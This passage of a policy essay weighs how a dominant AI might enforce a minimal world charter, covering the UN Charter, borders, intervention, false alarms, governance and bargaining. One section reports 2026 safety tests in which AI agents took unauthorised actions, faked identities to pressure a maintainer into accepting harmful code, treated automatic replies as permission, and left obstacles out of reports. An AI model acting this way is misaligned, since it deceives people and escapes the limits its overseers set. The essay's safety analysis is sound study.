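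Self-defence is just as disputed. Article 51 refers to an armed attack that "occurs", but many governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, and some when it is only likely. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel said then that it was acting before a threat became unstoppable, and it said the same when it attacked Iran in 2025. The United States took part in the 2025 attack.

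A reliable enforcer would make much of this argument unnecessary, because no state would need to strike first if the AI would stop the attack anyway. But the AI would still have to decide how early to act. In the scene at the border, it disables the tanks as the invasion begins, but it would have to act earlier against a missile or a pathogen. The Charter lets the Security Council act on any "threat to the peace", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything the Council agrees to treat as one. The need for agreement limits this power. An AI given the same wording would not need anyone's vote, so its charter would have to define threats much more narrowly.

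Disputed governments cause another problem. Foreign troops do not violate Article 2(4) if the country's government has invited them. Russia defended its 2014 intervention in Crimea partly with a letter from Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president whom parliament had just removed after he fled. An enforcer would need a rule for deciding whose invitation counted. Accepting whoever controls the capital would reward coups, while accepting only elected leaders would deny decent peoples and other nonliberal societies a right that democracies had. Deferring to a General Assembly vote would be more neutral between political systems, but governments would vote for their allies.

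More power would make one answer to each of these questions final without making it correct. That would help states that need to know what the rules allow, but it would seriously harm states that lose because of a doubtful interpretation.

### Responsibility to protect, and what happened in Libya

After the genocides in Rwanda in 1994 and Srebrenica in 1995, many governments came to think that Article 2(7) gave murderous regimes too much protection. At a UN summit in 2005, they agreed that every state has a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if a state "manifestly" failed to do so and peaceful means were inadequate.

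The agreement changed what governments could say in their defence, since a regime could no longer claim that mass murder was an internal matter. It did not create a new right to invade. The Council could already use force over domestic affairs that it considered a threat to the peace, and the permanent members kept their vetoes. The crimes the agreement lists are close to the grave cases in which Rawls permits intervention.

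The Council applied the idea to Libya in March 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. Ten members voted to authorise "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, except a foreign occupation force. Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. NATO aircraft stopped the advance, but the campaign continued for seven months, until rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi.

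NATO governments argued that Libyan civilians would never be safe while Muammar Gaddafi ruled. Russia, China and several others replied that they had allowed intervention to protect civilians, not to change the regime. In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Brazil proposed stricter reporting and monitoring of any use of force the Council authorised. Governments continued to endorse the responsibility to protect in general, but the Council never authorised a military campaign to protect civilians in Syria, where the war killed hundreds of thousands of people.

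Libya shows why nonliberal governments might fear even a short list of basic rights, since permission to stop a massacre can be used to choose the next government. A dominant AI would have less excuse than NATO for doing this. NATO had limited time and could only bomb, while the AI could disable the artillery around a city and stay as long as necessary. But the Security Council's members could at least refuse to authorise the next campaign. States that objected to how a dominant AI had used its permission would need a comparable way to refuse it permission the next time.

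### The gap in change

In February 2022 Kenya's ambassador to the UN, Martin Kimani, told the Security Council that African states had agreed to "settle for the borders that we inherited". Fazal quotes his explanation that they wanted something greater, "forged in peace", even though the borders did not satisfy them. Colonial powers had drawn many of these borders through the territory of a single people or around peoples who did not want to live together. Reopening them all could have led to decades of war.

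Fazal draws on two other scholars' work to describe the settlement's drawbacks. Boaz Atzili found that when borders are secure, rulers of weak states do not have to make those states effective. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. Ann Hironaka found that the norm has also helped to prolong civil wars, since outsiders who cannot take a rival's land can still weaken it by supporting a rebellion there.

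A dominant AI would increase both the benefit and the drawback. Some violations of the Charter's rules have had results that few people now want to undo. In 1971 the Pakistani army killed a very large number of civilians in East Pakistan, and millions fled to India. India invaded in December and helped East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh, while the Soviet Union vetoed calls in the Security Council for a ceasefire. An AI that enforced only a ban on invasion would have disarmed the Indian army. An AI that also stopped genocide might have halted the killing, but the survivors would still have been citizens of the state that had attacked them.

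States can change borders peacefully if everyone concerned agrees, as the Czechs and Slovaks did in 1993. *International Norms of Territorial Integrity and the Balkan Wars of the 1990s* describes consent as the only route that current norms allow. But consent often follows violence. Sudan's government accepted a referendum on southern independence only after two long civil wars. If the AI suppressed civil wars as well as wars between states, a government in that position would have little reason to negotiate. If it allowed civil wars, people who wanted a new border would have to fight one without foreign help.

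On its first day, the AI would also have to decide which borders to protect. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) finds that peace treaties have declined and that other states often refuse to recognise what an attacker has taken. As a result, the legal border and the front line differ in places such as Crimea and northern Cyprus. If the AI enforced the legal border, it would have to begin by expelling armies, some of which have been in place for decades, but if it enforced the front line, it would permanently reward whoever had attacked before it arrived.

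*Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani, 2009) provides some evidence that a treaty's wording matters. Over two centuries, general guarantees of territorial integrity reduced conflict over land, while treaties that banned only gains by force were associated with more of it. Governments may sign the narrower treaties where they already expect conflict, so this does not prove that the treaties caused it. The norm of territorial integrity had its strongest effects through pressure from other states that had accepted it. It is unclear whether states would keep up that pressure once they could leave enforcement to an AI.

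### A province secedes and invites foreign troops

Suppose a province votes to leave its country. The central government rejects the vote and sends in its army, and the province's leaders ask a neighbouring state for help. The neighbour's troops are ready to cross the border.

The Charter does not prohibit a province from declaring independence. Article 2(4) restricts what states do to one another, and the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration had not violated international law. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening as long as the matter remains domestic. The central government may use its army against the province, subject to the laws of war and human rights law.

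The legality of the neighbour's help depends on whether the province has become a state. If it has, it may ask for collective self-defence under Article 51, and the central government's soldiers are the invaders. If it hasn't, the neighbour is violating Article 2(4), and the central government may ask its own allies for help against the neighbour. The Charter does not define a state. In practice, other governments decide whether to recognise one, and they often disagree, as they still do about Kosovo. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the Court warned that little would remain of the rule against intervention if opposition groups could invite foreign forces as governments can.

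The Security Council could settle the matter under Article 39, unless the neighbour or a close ally has a veto. Russia followed this route in 2022. On 21 February it recognised Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of Ukraine partly controlled by forces it supported, as independent states. Three days later it invaded, citing their request for help and Article 51.

A dominant AI could stop the neighbour's troops, and the simplest rule would be to stop them whenever the central government had not consented to their entry. That rule would have blocked Russia's manoeuvre, but it would also leave the province without outside military help against the army sent to subdue it. Letting the AI recognise the province after a referendum would help genuine independence movements, but it would encourage neighbours to stage referendums, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014.

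The better rule is probably to keep foreign troops out, no matter who invites them, and to act against the central government only if it starts killing civilians on a large scale. But even under this rule, the AI would not be neutral about the border. From 1991, American, British and, at first, French aircraft kept Saddam Hussein's air force away from the Kurds of northern Iraq, and within a few years the Kurds had their own parliament and army. If the AI protected the province for as long as it was in danger, the province would become independent in practice, even though nobody had authorised the AI to move a border.

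## How few rules could there be, and could an AI keep to them?

The shortest charter would contain one rule, that no state may invade another. It would protect small countries from large neighbours, and enforcing it would take little spying, because an army big enough to conquer a country is hard to hide from satellites. But a government that wanted to dominate its neighbours could instead use a pathogen or an AI stronger than the enforcer, and the rule would not protect people whose own government was killing them. Most proposals therefore add rules, and each addition gives the AI more to watch and judge.

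### Building up the list

A ban on weapons of mass destruction would stop groups too small to have an army. It would require inspecting ordinary industry, since equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Without inspection, the ban would achieve little. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades. The nuclear powers would also have to disarm or obtain an exemption. They would have less need to deter one another but might want to keep some warheads in case the enforcer failed.

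Some people would start with a ban on any AI able to defeat the enforcer, because that ban protects all the other rules. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a "Guardian AI", inspired by Charles Stross's novels, that would interfere in human affairs only to stop anyone from building another powerful AI. The reader would also ban self-replicating weapons, such as engineered germs, but thinks that general peacekeeping makes the idea much more complicated. Such a guardian would let ordinary wars continue and would never have to decide who started one, but it would still have to watch laboratories and data centres everywhere.

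Bans on genocide and slavery would protect people from their own government even when outsiders are in no danger, but how much they protect would depend heavily on their wording. The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers attempts to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, but the UN-backed court that tried its surviving leaders convicted them of genocide only for killing members of the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. It treated other killings as crimes against humanity. An AI that followed the convention's definition would have had to ignore most of the deaths. The definition of slavery is also disputed. The main treaty on forced labour exempts conscription and some prison labour, so the founders would have to decide when prison labour counts as slavery.

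A right to leave would give people a way out of a bad society without requiring the AI to reform it. To enforce the right, the AI would have to override exit bans. It might also have to make some country admit the people who left, because the right is useless to someone with nowhere to go.

The last candidate is a ban on permanent AI-enforced tyranny. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and a government whose police were machines could do without them. Nobody can know in advance which tyrannies will be permanent, so the founders might instead ban a mechanism, such as building an AI that coerces a country's people and that no later government can switch off. The enforcer would have to inspect every country's police and military systems. It might also need an exemption for itself, since no single government could switch it off either.

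A charter could stop at the ban on rival AIs and still prevent most catastrophes that cross borders. But such a charter would be hard to defend, because the enforcer would also block the foreign armies that have sometimes ended mass killing, as India's did in East Pakistan. An AI that prevents these interventions ought to provide another remedy, at least for the worst cases. This argument supports the right to leave and the ban on permanent tyranny less strongly, because both would involve the AI in the everyday work of governments that are not committing mass killing.

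### When does pressure become aggression?

Even a charter that banned only aggression would leave the AI with difficult decisions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why with an imaginary rule against taking vehicles into a park. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) applies his example to giving rules to AI. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, an ambulance, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Hart thought that words have a settled core of meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, where whoever applies the rule has to use discretion. Adding definitions does not remove the penumbra, because definitions are made of words too. Caputo notes that the law sometimes counts bees as fish. In 2022 a Californian court ruled that the state could protect bumblebees as "fish" because the relevant law defined fish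 to include invertebrates.

Tanks crossing a border are a clear case of "aggression". One reader of the night-watchman proposal asked about a less clear case, in which China sends police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. The General Assembly lists blockades as an example of aggression, but a large country can do similar damage by closing its own ports and pipelines to a neighbour that depends on them.

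Cyberattacks are harder to classify. One that opens a dam can kill as many people as a bomb. One that erases a country's bank records may kill nobody but still do more economic damage than a border raid. Stealing documents is spying, which most governments do. The AI could judge attacks by their effects, but it would then have to say how much economic damage is as serious as an invasion.

A foreign government that secretly changes the vote count in another country's election has chosen that country's rulers, which is much of what conquerors want. Paying for advertisements is only an attempt to persuade people. AI could make persuasion far more powerful. Another reader worried that one superpower might use a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture, but admitted that legitimate and illegitimate influence are harder to tell apart than peace and invasion. An enforcer that policed such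 influence would have to judge political speech all over the world.

Pollution also crosses borders. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State. Rising seas could eventually make some island countries uninhabitable, a more complete loss of territory than most invasions cause. But if the AI counted greenhouse gases as aggression, it would be setting every country's energy policy. It could reach that point through a series of individually reasonable analogies, without ever intending to exceed its charter.

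### Limited powers in America and Europe

The United States Constitution allows Congress to regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1941 an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, harvested more wheat than his federal quota allowed, and said he meant to use the extra on his own farm. The Supreme Court ruled against him the following year, reasoning that his wheat alone hardly mattered but that many farmers growing their own would affect the national price. In 1964 the Court let Congress use the same power to ban racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants. Few people now regret that decision, though the segregated states had claimed such matters were theirs to settle.

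The Court set a limit in 1995, when it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. The government had argued that guns disrupt education and that poor education harms the economy. The justices objected that this reasoning would leave almost nothing outside Congress's power. The case was the first in nearly sixty years in which they found that a law on private conduct exceeded the commerce power. In 2012 they held that Congress could not use this power to make people buy health insurance, but they upheld the penalty as a tax on people who didn't buy it.

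The European Union has only the powers that its members give it, and one of these is to harmonise national laws so that the common market works. In 1998 it used this power to ban nearly all tobacco advertising. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban in 2000, partly because forbidding advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols did not help trade between countries. Legislators passed a narrower ban, which the Court upheld in 2006. Germany's constitutional court also claims the right to judge whether EU institutions have exceeded their powers. In 2020 it ruled that the European Central Bank had done so by buying government bonds without properly justifying the programme.

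These courts slowed the growth of central power more than they reversed it, and they could do so only because officials obeyed them. EU members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020. A dominant AI could ignore any court, and no society could leave its reach.

An AI might seek new powers less than politicians do, since it has no voters to please, but governments would probably urge it to take them. A country that was losing its coast to the sea, or its hospital records to hackers, would have a strong incentive to call the harm aggression and demand that the AI stop it.

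### What the enforcer would have to watch

The rule against rival AIs would probably widen the most, because the reasoning in Filburn's case fits it well. One researcher's home computer could never train a rival to the enforcer, but many thousands working together might. Chip factories, power stations and published research all affect how soon somebody could build a rival, so an enforcer trying to make sure that nobody did would have a reason to watch all of them.

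One reader of the night-watchman proposal suggests how to make such surveillance less dangerous. Police need a reason to search a house because they enforce hundreds of laws and might find evidence of something else. Inspectors who enforced a single ban could search more widely if they could report only violations of it. An AI inspector, unlike a human one, could have its memory wiped after filing its report. Another reader replied that people would distrust any promise to search only for bioweapons, and that even an honest programme would set a precedent that someone would be tempted to use for other things. Forethought hopes that "structured transparency", a set of methods for limiting what an inspector can learn and pass on, will make a narrow remit possible.

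The memory-wiping idea would help most if societies could check the inspectors for themselves and if the inspectors were separate from the enforcer. A single AI that inspected laboratories, guarded borders and looked for signs of permanent tyranny would have a use for almost everything it saw. Voluntary inspections would be less intrusive, and some researchers are exploring them for biology laboratories that want to reassure one another. But they don't help much if the weapon is cheap and easy to make, because the person making it won't volunteer for inspection.

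### Precise rules or broad standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit, from broad standards, such as a duty to drive safely. People can know in advance whether they are obeying a precise rule, but they can also obey its words while evading its purpose. If the charter defined invasion as uniformed soldiers crossing a border, an aggressor could send soldiers without insignia, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014. A ban on "aggression" would cover those soldiers, but it would also let the AI decide that a hostile broadcast was aggression.

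The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines the two. It bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and separately lists particular chemicals for closer inspection. The lists did not include Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the general ban already covered them. Governments agreed to add Novichoks to the lists the following year.

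As Caputo explains it, Hart's remedy for doubtful cases is precedent. Each decision settles one point, and people can predict the next decision from those in similar cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that people who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular case, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". Such agreements would suit a world of very different societies. A religious state and a liberal one might both condemn a blockade that starved civilians, one because scripture forbids it and the other because it violates human rights.

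Caputo warns that an AI given only a general principle will interpret it by its own sense of the words. He suggests having AI generate concrete examples of what a principle might require, and asking people which examples match their understanding. Governments could do this with thousands of imaginary cyberattacks and blockades before they switched on an enforcer. American federal courts rule only on real disputes, but waiting for those would be riskier with an enforcer nobody could resist. Caputo concedes that AI may mostly produce examples near the core of a word's meaning, where people need the least help. Examples also won't resolve a dispute that is really about values.

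A sensible charter might let the AI use force only under precise rules, and let it issue at most a public warning when someone breaches a broader standard. An aggressor who found a loophole in the rules would then escape force until people amended them. That delay would be tolerable for pollution or propaganda, but it could be disastrous for an engineered pathogen. The ban on weapons of mass destruction therefore needs a broad standard that the AI can use force to uphold, so it also needs the most careful checking of facts.

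### Fifty false alarms a year

Suppose an AI enforcing clear rules notices 50,000 alarming events in a year, such as troop movements, odd orders of laboratory supplies and sudden surges in computing. Five of them are real attacks in preparation. The AI recognises 99% of real attacks and mistakes 0.1% of harmless events for attacks. On average, it stops 4.95 attacks a year and makes about 50 wrongful interventions. Only about one intervention in eleven is justified, even though the AI is very accurate, because harmless events outnumber attacks by about ten thousand to one.

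Successful deterrence would make the ratio worse. If it left only one real attack a year, the AI would still make about 50 mistakes, so only about one intervention in fifty would be justified.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes. With five real attacks a year, the interventions do more good than harm if an attack would cause more than about ten times the damage of a mistaken intervention. It would be acceptable to wrongly seal fifty laboratories to prevent five pandemics, but not to wrongly destroy the weapons of fifty armies to prevent five border raids.

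The table shows how different procedures change the result. The second check also recognises 99% of real attacks, and the AI acts only if both checks agree.

| Procedure | Wrongful interventions | Attacks stopped per year | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 50 a year | 4.95 | One in 20 years |
| A second check, fully independent | One in 20 years | 4.90 | One in 10 years |
| A second check that repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 10 a year | 4.90 | One in 10 years |
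| One check, then a temporary hold that clears nine in ten false alarms | 50 brief, of which 5 become lasting | 4.95 | One in 20 years |

An independent second check almost eliminates wrongful interventions but doubles the number of missed attacks. Most of the benefit disappears if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, as two AIs from the same developers probably would. A human panel would make different mistakes, but it would need more time.

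A reversible first response instead makes each mistake less harmful. The night watchman would warn a government before disabling its weapons, and a government that was only holding an exercise could explain itself or send the troops home. A warning is a bad first response to a terrorist with a pathogen, who might release it at once. There, the first response has to prevent the harm by itself, for example by sealing the laboratory for two days while inspectors look inside.

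### Do current systems stay within their scope?

The calculation assumes an AI that makes honest mistakes but never knowingly goes beyond its job. Current systems sometimes knowingly go beyond theirs. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a difficult hacking exercise 122 times with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it apparently did so to finish its task.

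AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards and allowed internet access, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. Some agents still broke those limits when they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic reported four earlier incidents with a different cause. Its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. An enforcer could likewise break its charter because it was wrong about its situation.

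AISI later tested OpenAI's models entirely in simulation. GPT-5.5 never completed an unauthorised attack on outside software, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. An AI enforcer required to consult a human council could turn the consultation into a formality in the same way.

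OpenAI says that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be right, since a model can behave well in ordinary work and badly in a hard hacking exercise. But OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain finds it hard to balance this persistence against restraint, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

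Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a newer version in November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report on that version, which rates it about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The newer version was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test.

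An enforcer would face a severe tension between persistence and restraint. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and preventing every pandemic forever is nearly impossible. Founders who demanded perfect prevention would give the AI a reason to exceed its remit. They might get a safer enforcer by accepting that it would sometimes fail.

None of this shows how a future enforcer would behave. Developers built the current models for office work, software and research, AISI tested them without their usual safeguards, and the night-watchman proposal assumes that researchers will have solved alignment first. Good test results would not be enough either. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Suppose the founders would accept one serious breach of scope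 every ten years. With 50,000 alarming events a year, that is one breach in 500,000 events, so they would need 1.5 million faultless trials to show with that confidence that the AI met their standard. Even that result would mean little if the AI could tell the trials from real crises. The founders would then need evidence from inside the system, such as a reliable way to read its aims, which nobody has yet.

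## Who would set the limits, and who could change them?

Somebody would have to write a dominant AI's charter, interpret it, amend it and, if necessary, switch the AI off. Different bodies could hold these four powers. In the United States, a convention wrote the Constitution, courts interpret it, and Congress and the states can amend it. Voters can replace the people who run the American government, but they could not vote out a dominant AI, so its charter would need to provide another way to stop it.

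| Possible holder | Writing the rules | Interpreting them | Amending them | Switching the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers | Can build the AI, but may exempt themselves | Would favour their allies | Few parties to persuade, but they may serve themselves | Can act fast, but one might do so before an attack |
| All states equally | Protects small states, but great powers may refuse | Too slow, and votes follow alliances | Workable by majority, hardly ever by unanimity | Too slow in an emergency |
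| The world's people, by vote | Best claim to consent, but populous countries dominate | Impractical case by case | Possible for rare, simple changes | Possible for a planned retirement |
| A court or panel | Has no mandate of its own | Well suited, if it can check the facts | Would be changing the rules it applies | Could order a pause when the AI exceeds its charter |
| The AI itself | Could suggest drafts | Unavoidable in the first minutes of an attack | Could free itself from its limits | Would be judging its own faults |

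The great powers would help write the rules, because nobody else could build the AI. The AI would have to interpret the rules alone when an attack began, but a court could review its decision afterwards and order it to undo the damage. The founders would also want some way to overrule the court, because judges could change the rules without anyone's consent by stretching the meaning of a clause.

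### Three routes to shared rules

The philosopher Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks how anyone could fairly choose principles for AI when people disagree about morality. He doesn't think finding the true moral theory would help much. Its discoverers could not convince everyone by evidence and argument, and if they built it into a powerful AI anyway, they would be imposing it on people who still disagreed. He therefore looks for fair procedures and considers three. The procedures are meant for AI in general, but they could also produce a charter for an enforcer.

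The first is to look for principles that people with many different outlooks already support. Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. One person may support them because human life is sacred, another because the state has a contract with its citizens, and a third because they reduce suffering. Gabriel cites work that finds justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

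Nonliberal societies could probably accept this procedure most easily, since nobody has to give up a religion or philosophy to join. But Gabriel argues that rights not to suffer harm, though widely supported, give an AI little guidance about what to do, while rights to goods such as food and health care give more guidance but have less support. This trade-off matters less in a thin order, because the enforcer is only supposed to prevent a few things.

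Gabriel's second procedure is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their moral beliefs or their place in society. He suggests that they would want AI to be safe and would probably want opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, or even insist that it benefit the world's worst-off people first. This procedure is a problem for nonliberal societies because it puts persons behind the veil, as Rawls's cosmopolitan critics wanted, and so would probably lead to liberal rights in every country. A decent people would probably insist on Rawls's version, which puts peoples behind the veil instead.

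The third procedure is to add up individual views, by combining preferences or by voting. Social choice theory, which studies these methods, has found that all of them have serious flaws. Suppose three equal blocs must choose among a charter that bans only war, a middle charter that also bans genocide and slavery, and a full charter that enforces every right in the Universal Declaration.

- The first bloc dislikes interference, so it ranks the war-only charter first, the middle one second and the full one last.
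- The second bloc ranks the middle charter first, the full one second and the war-only one last.
- The third bloc wants the full charter. It ranks the middle one last, because it fears that a short official list would make all other rights look optional.

Two blocs prefer the war-only charter to the middle one, two prefer the middle one to the full one, and two prefer the full one to the war-only one, so no charter beats both of the others. If the blocs vote on two charters and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the charter.

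Gabriel also asks whether individuals or states should vote. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, but if each state had one vote, countries with roughly 8% of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. Many governments that hold no elections would accept a vote among states but not a referendum among their own people. A fair referendum would also require free debate in every country, and an order that guaranteed such debate would no longer be minimal.

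Voting by individuals would face another problem if digital minds could vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such a mind could copy itself, with its political opinions, until the copies outnumbered human voters. They mention one remedy, making voting rights hereditary, so that anyone who creates a new voter has to share an existing vote with it.

### Is there a consensus on human rights?

Almost every country formally supports human rights and has ratified the two main covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. China and the United States are the countries most likely to write an enforcer's charter, but Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2018 that China had not ratified the first covenant and the United States had not ratified the second.

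Many governments ratified human rights treaties with reservations, which are statements that they do not accept particular terms. When the United States ratified the covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed as children. Saudi Arabia joined the convention on discrimination against women in 2000 on condition that Islamic law would prevail wherever the two conflicted. Several European governments objected to both reservations.

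Even a ratification without reservations is weak evidence of what a government would accept from a dominant AI. Governments ratified these treaties knowing that nobody could force them to comply, and some might have refused if there had been an enforcer.

Some Asian governments have disputed how far the consensus extends. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, they called human rights universal but said that others must bear in mind each region's history, culture and religion. The economist Amartya Sen replied that Asia has no single set of values and has its own traditions of tolerance, such as those of the Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar. Asian human rights groups also met in Bangkok and issued a declaration rejecting the governments' position. Yet the governments did not dispute everything. Singapore's foreign minister, Wong Kan Seng, told a UN conference later that year that nobody claims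 torture as part of their cultural heritage.

The Cairo Declaration, which Muslim governments adopted in 1990, included rights to life and protection from torture but made every right subject to Islamic law. Traditional versions of that law punish leaving Islam, so the declaration did not clearly protect the freedom to change one's religion. The Sudanese legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who supports that freedom, argues that Muslims can find a basis for it by reinterpreting Islamic sources. He thinks human rights will last in Muslim societies only if people there come to support them by debating these questions among themselves. A dominant AI could stop executions for apostasy at once, but if he is right, it could not create that support.

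Postcolonial writers object to who does the enforcing. The Kenyan-born legal scholar Makau Mutua argues that human rights campaigns often cast non-Western states as savages, their people as victims, and Westerners as saviours. An AI enforcer built in California or Beijing would fit the saviour's role well. Mutua and others also note that when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, most of Africa was under colonial rule and only four African countries were UN members. But some of the most influential drafters were not Western, including Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings".

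Despite these disputes, there is general agreement, according to Bostrom and colleagues, that international law forbids slavery, torture and genocide without exception. A charter limited to such prohibitions could have broad consent for its content, but that consent would not cover a right to change religion, equality between men and women, or having an AI enforce any of the rules.

### What each side gets if talks fail

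Governments would also bargain over the charter, and its terms would depend heavily on what each government could expect without an agreement. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI* pointed out that a ban on war would change those expectations, because governments could no longer go to war as a last resort.

A large country and a small neighbour dispute a gas field worth 100 units. If they fight, the large country expects to end up with 60 and the small one with 10, because the fighting destroys the other 30. If they reach an agreement instead and share the 30 units saved equally, the large country gets 75 and the small one 25.

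Now an enforcer bans war. If talks fail, each country keeps the wells it already holds, worth 20 units to the large country and 40 to the small one, and nobody drills the rest. An agreement would let them drill the rest, which is worth another 40. If they split that equally, the large country ends up with 40 and the small one with 60. The ban has moved 35 units from the large country to the small one, even though it contains no rule about gas.

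*A night-watchman ASI* suggests the AI could settle unclear cases by working out a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have". In the last column below, the large country has three times the small one's weight, so it receives three quarters of what the two gain by agreeing.

| If talks fail | Without a deal (large / small) | Deal with equal weights | Deal with weights of 3 to 1 |
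|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 60 / 10 | 75 / 25 | 82.5 / 17.5 |
| Each keeps its own wells | 20 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 |

Weighting by power counts the large country's strength twice when war is possible, since its army has already improved what it gets without a deal. If a ban makes war impossible, the weights restore some of the advantage the large country lost. They cannot restore all of it here, because even if the large country received the entire gain from agreeing, it would end up with 60 units, less than the 75 it could get when it could threaten war.

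Great powers would realize this before they agreed to build the enforcer. Some might still accept equal weights, because avoiding a nuclear war is worth more than many gas fields. Others would ask for exemptions or build an AI of their own. Equal weights suit Rawls's idea of equal peoples much better, but founders who insisted on them might lose the consent of the countries they needed most.

The weights also need a definition. Fixing them in the charter at the founding would preserve the power of countries that might later decline. But if the AI recalculated them every year, governments would compete to build up whatever it counted as power.

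Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to settle the terms early. Nobody yet knows for certain who will build superintelligence or when, so governments are partly behind a real veil of ignorance. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives, and a cautious government might similarly prefer guaranteed independence to a gamble on ruling others. But Bostrom and colleagues admit that some places are less likely than others to build superintelligence first, and a government that thinks it is winning the race has less reason to insure itself against losing.

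### A simulated panel

*A night-watchman ASI* also suggests that the AI could simulate a named panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach. A simulated panel could hear a case in a second, and nobody could bribe or threaten its members. Powerful countries have rarely deferred to real judges, as a commenter on the post observed, although they could have found impartial ones. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with exceptions.

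The founders would still have to choose the panel and trust the AI's account of what the panel's members would say. If the AI got this wrong, or lied, the result would be its own judgement attributed to the panel. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related objection to Rawls's original position, that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all, not even a weaker kind. A country that loses a case before imaginary judges might reasonably reply that it never accepted their ruling.

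The founders could test the simulation by having the real panel decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the simulated rulings. If the panel agreed with all 100 rulings in a sample of 100, the founders could be about 95% confident that it would disagree with fewer than 3% of the rest. But random samples provide little evidence about rare cases, which are often the most important. The real panel should therefore hear any case involving lasting force, and its ruling should prevail.

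Even a real panel might not be independent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any person or group into almost anything. They suggest that in a world with such systems, consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. A panel judging a dominant AI could have advisers too, but the dominant AI would block or audit every system as capable as itself, so the panel's advisers would always be weaker than the AI it was judging.

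### The arithmetic of amendment

If changing the charter requires unanimity, a single holdout can block a correction that nearly every state wants. Suppose each of 193 states has a 99% chance of agreeing to the correction, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.99^193, or about 14%. If only five great powers have to agree, each with a 90% chance, the correction passes about 59% of the time. Real governments do not decide independently. If the 193 states voted as ten solid blocs, each with a 99% chance of agreeing, they would reach unanimity about 90% of the time.

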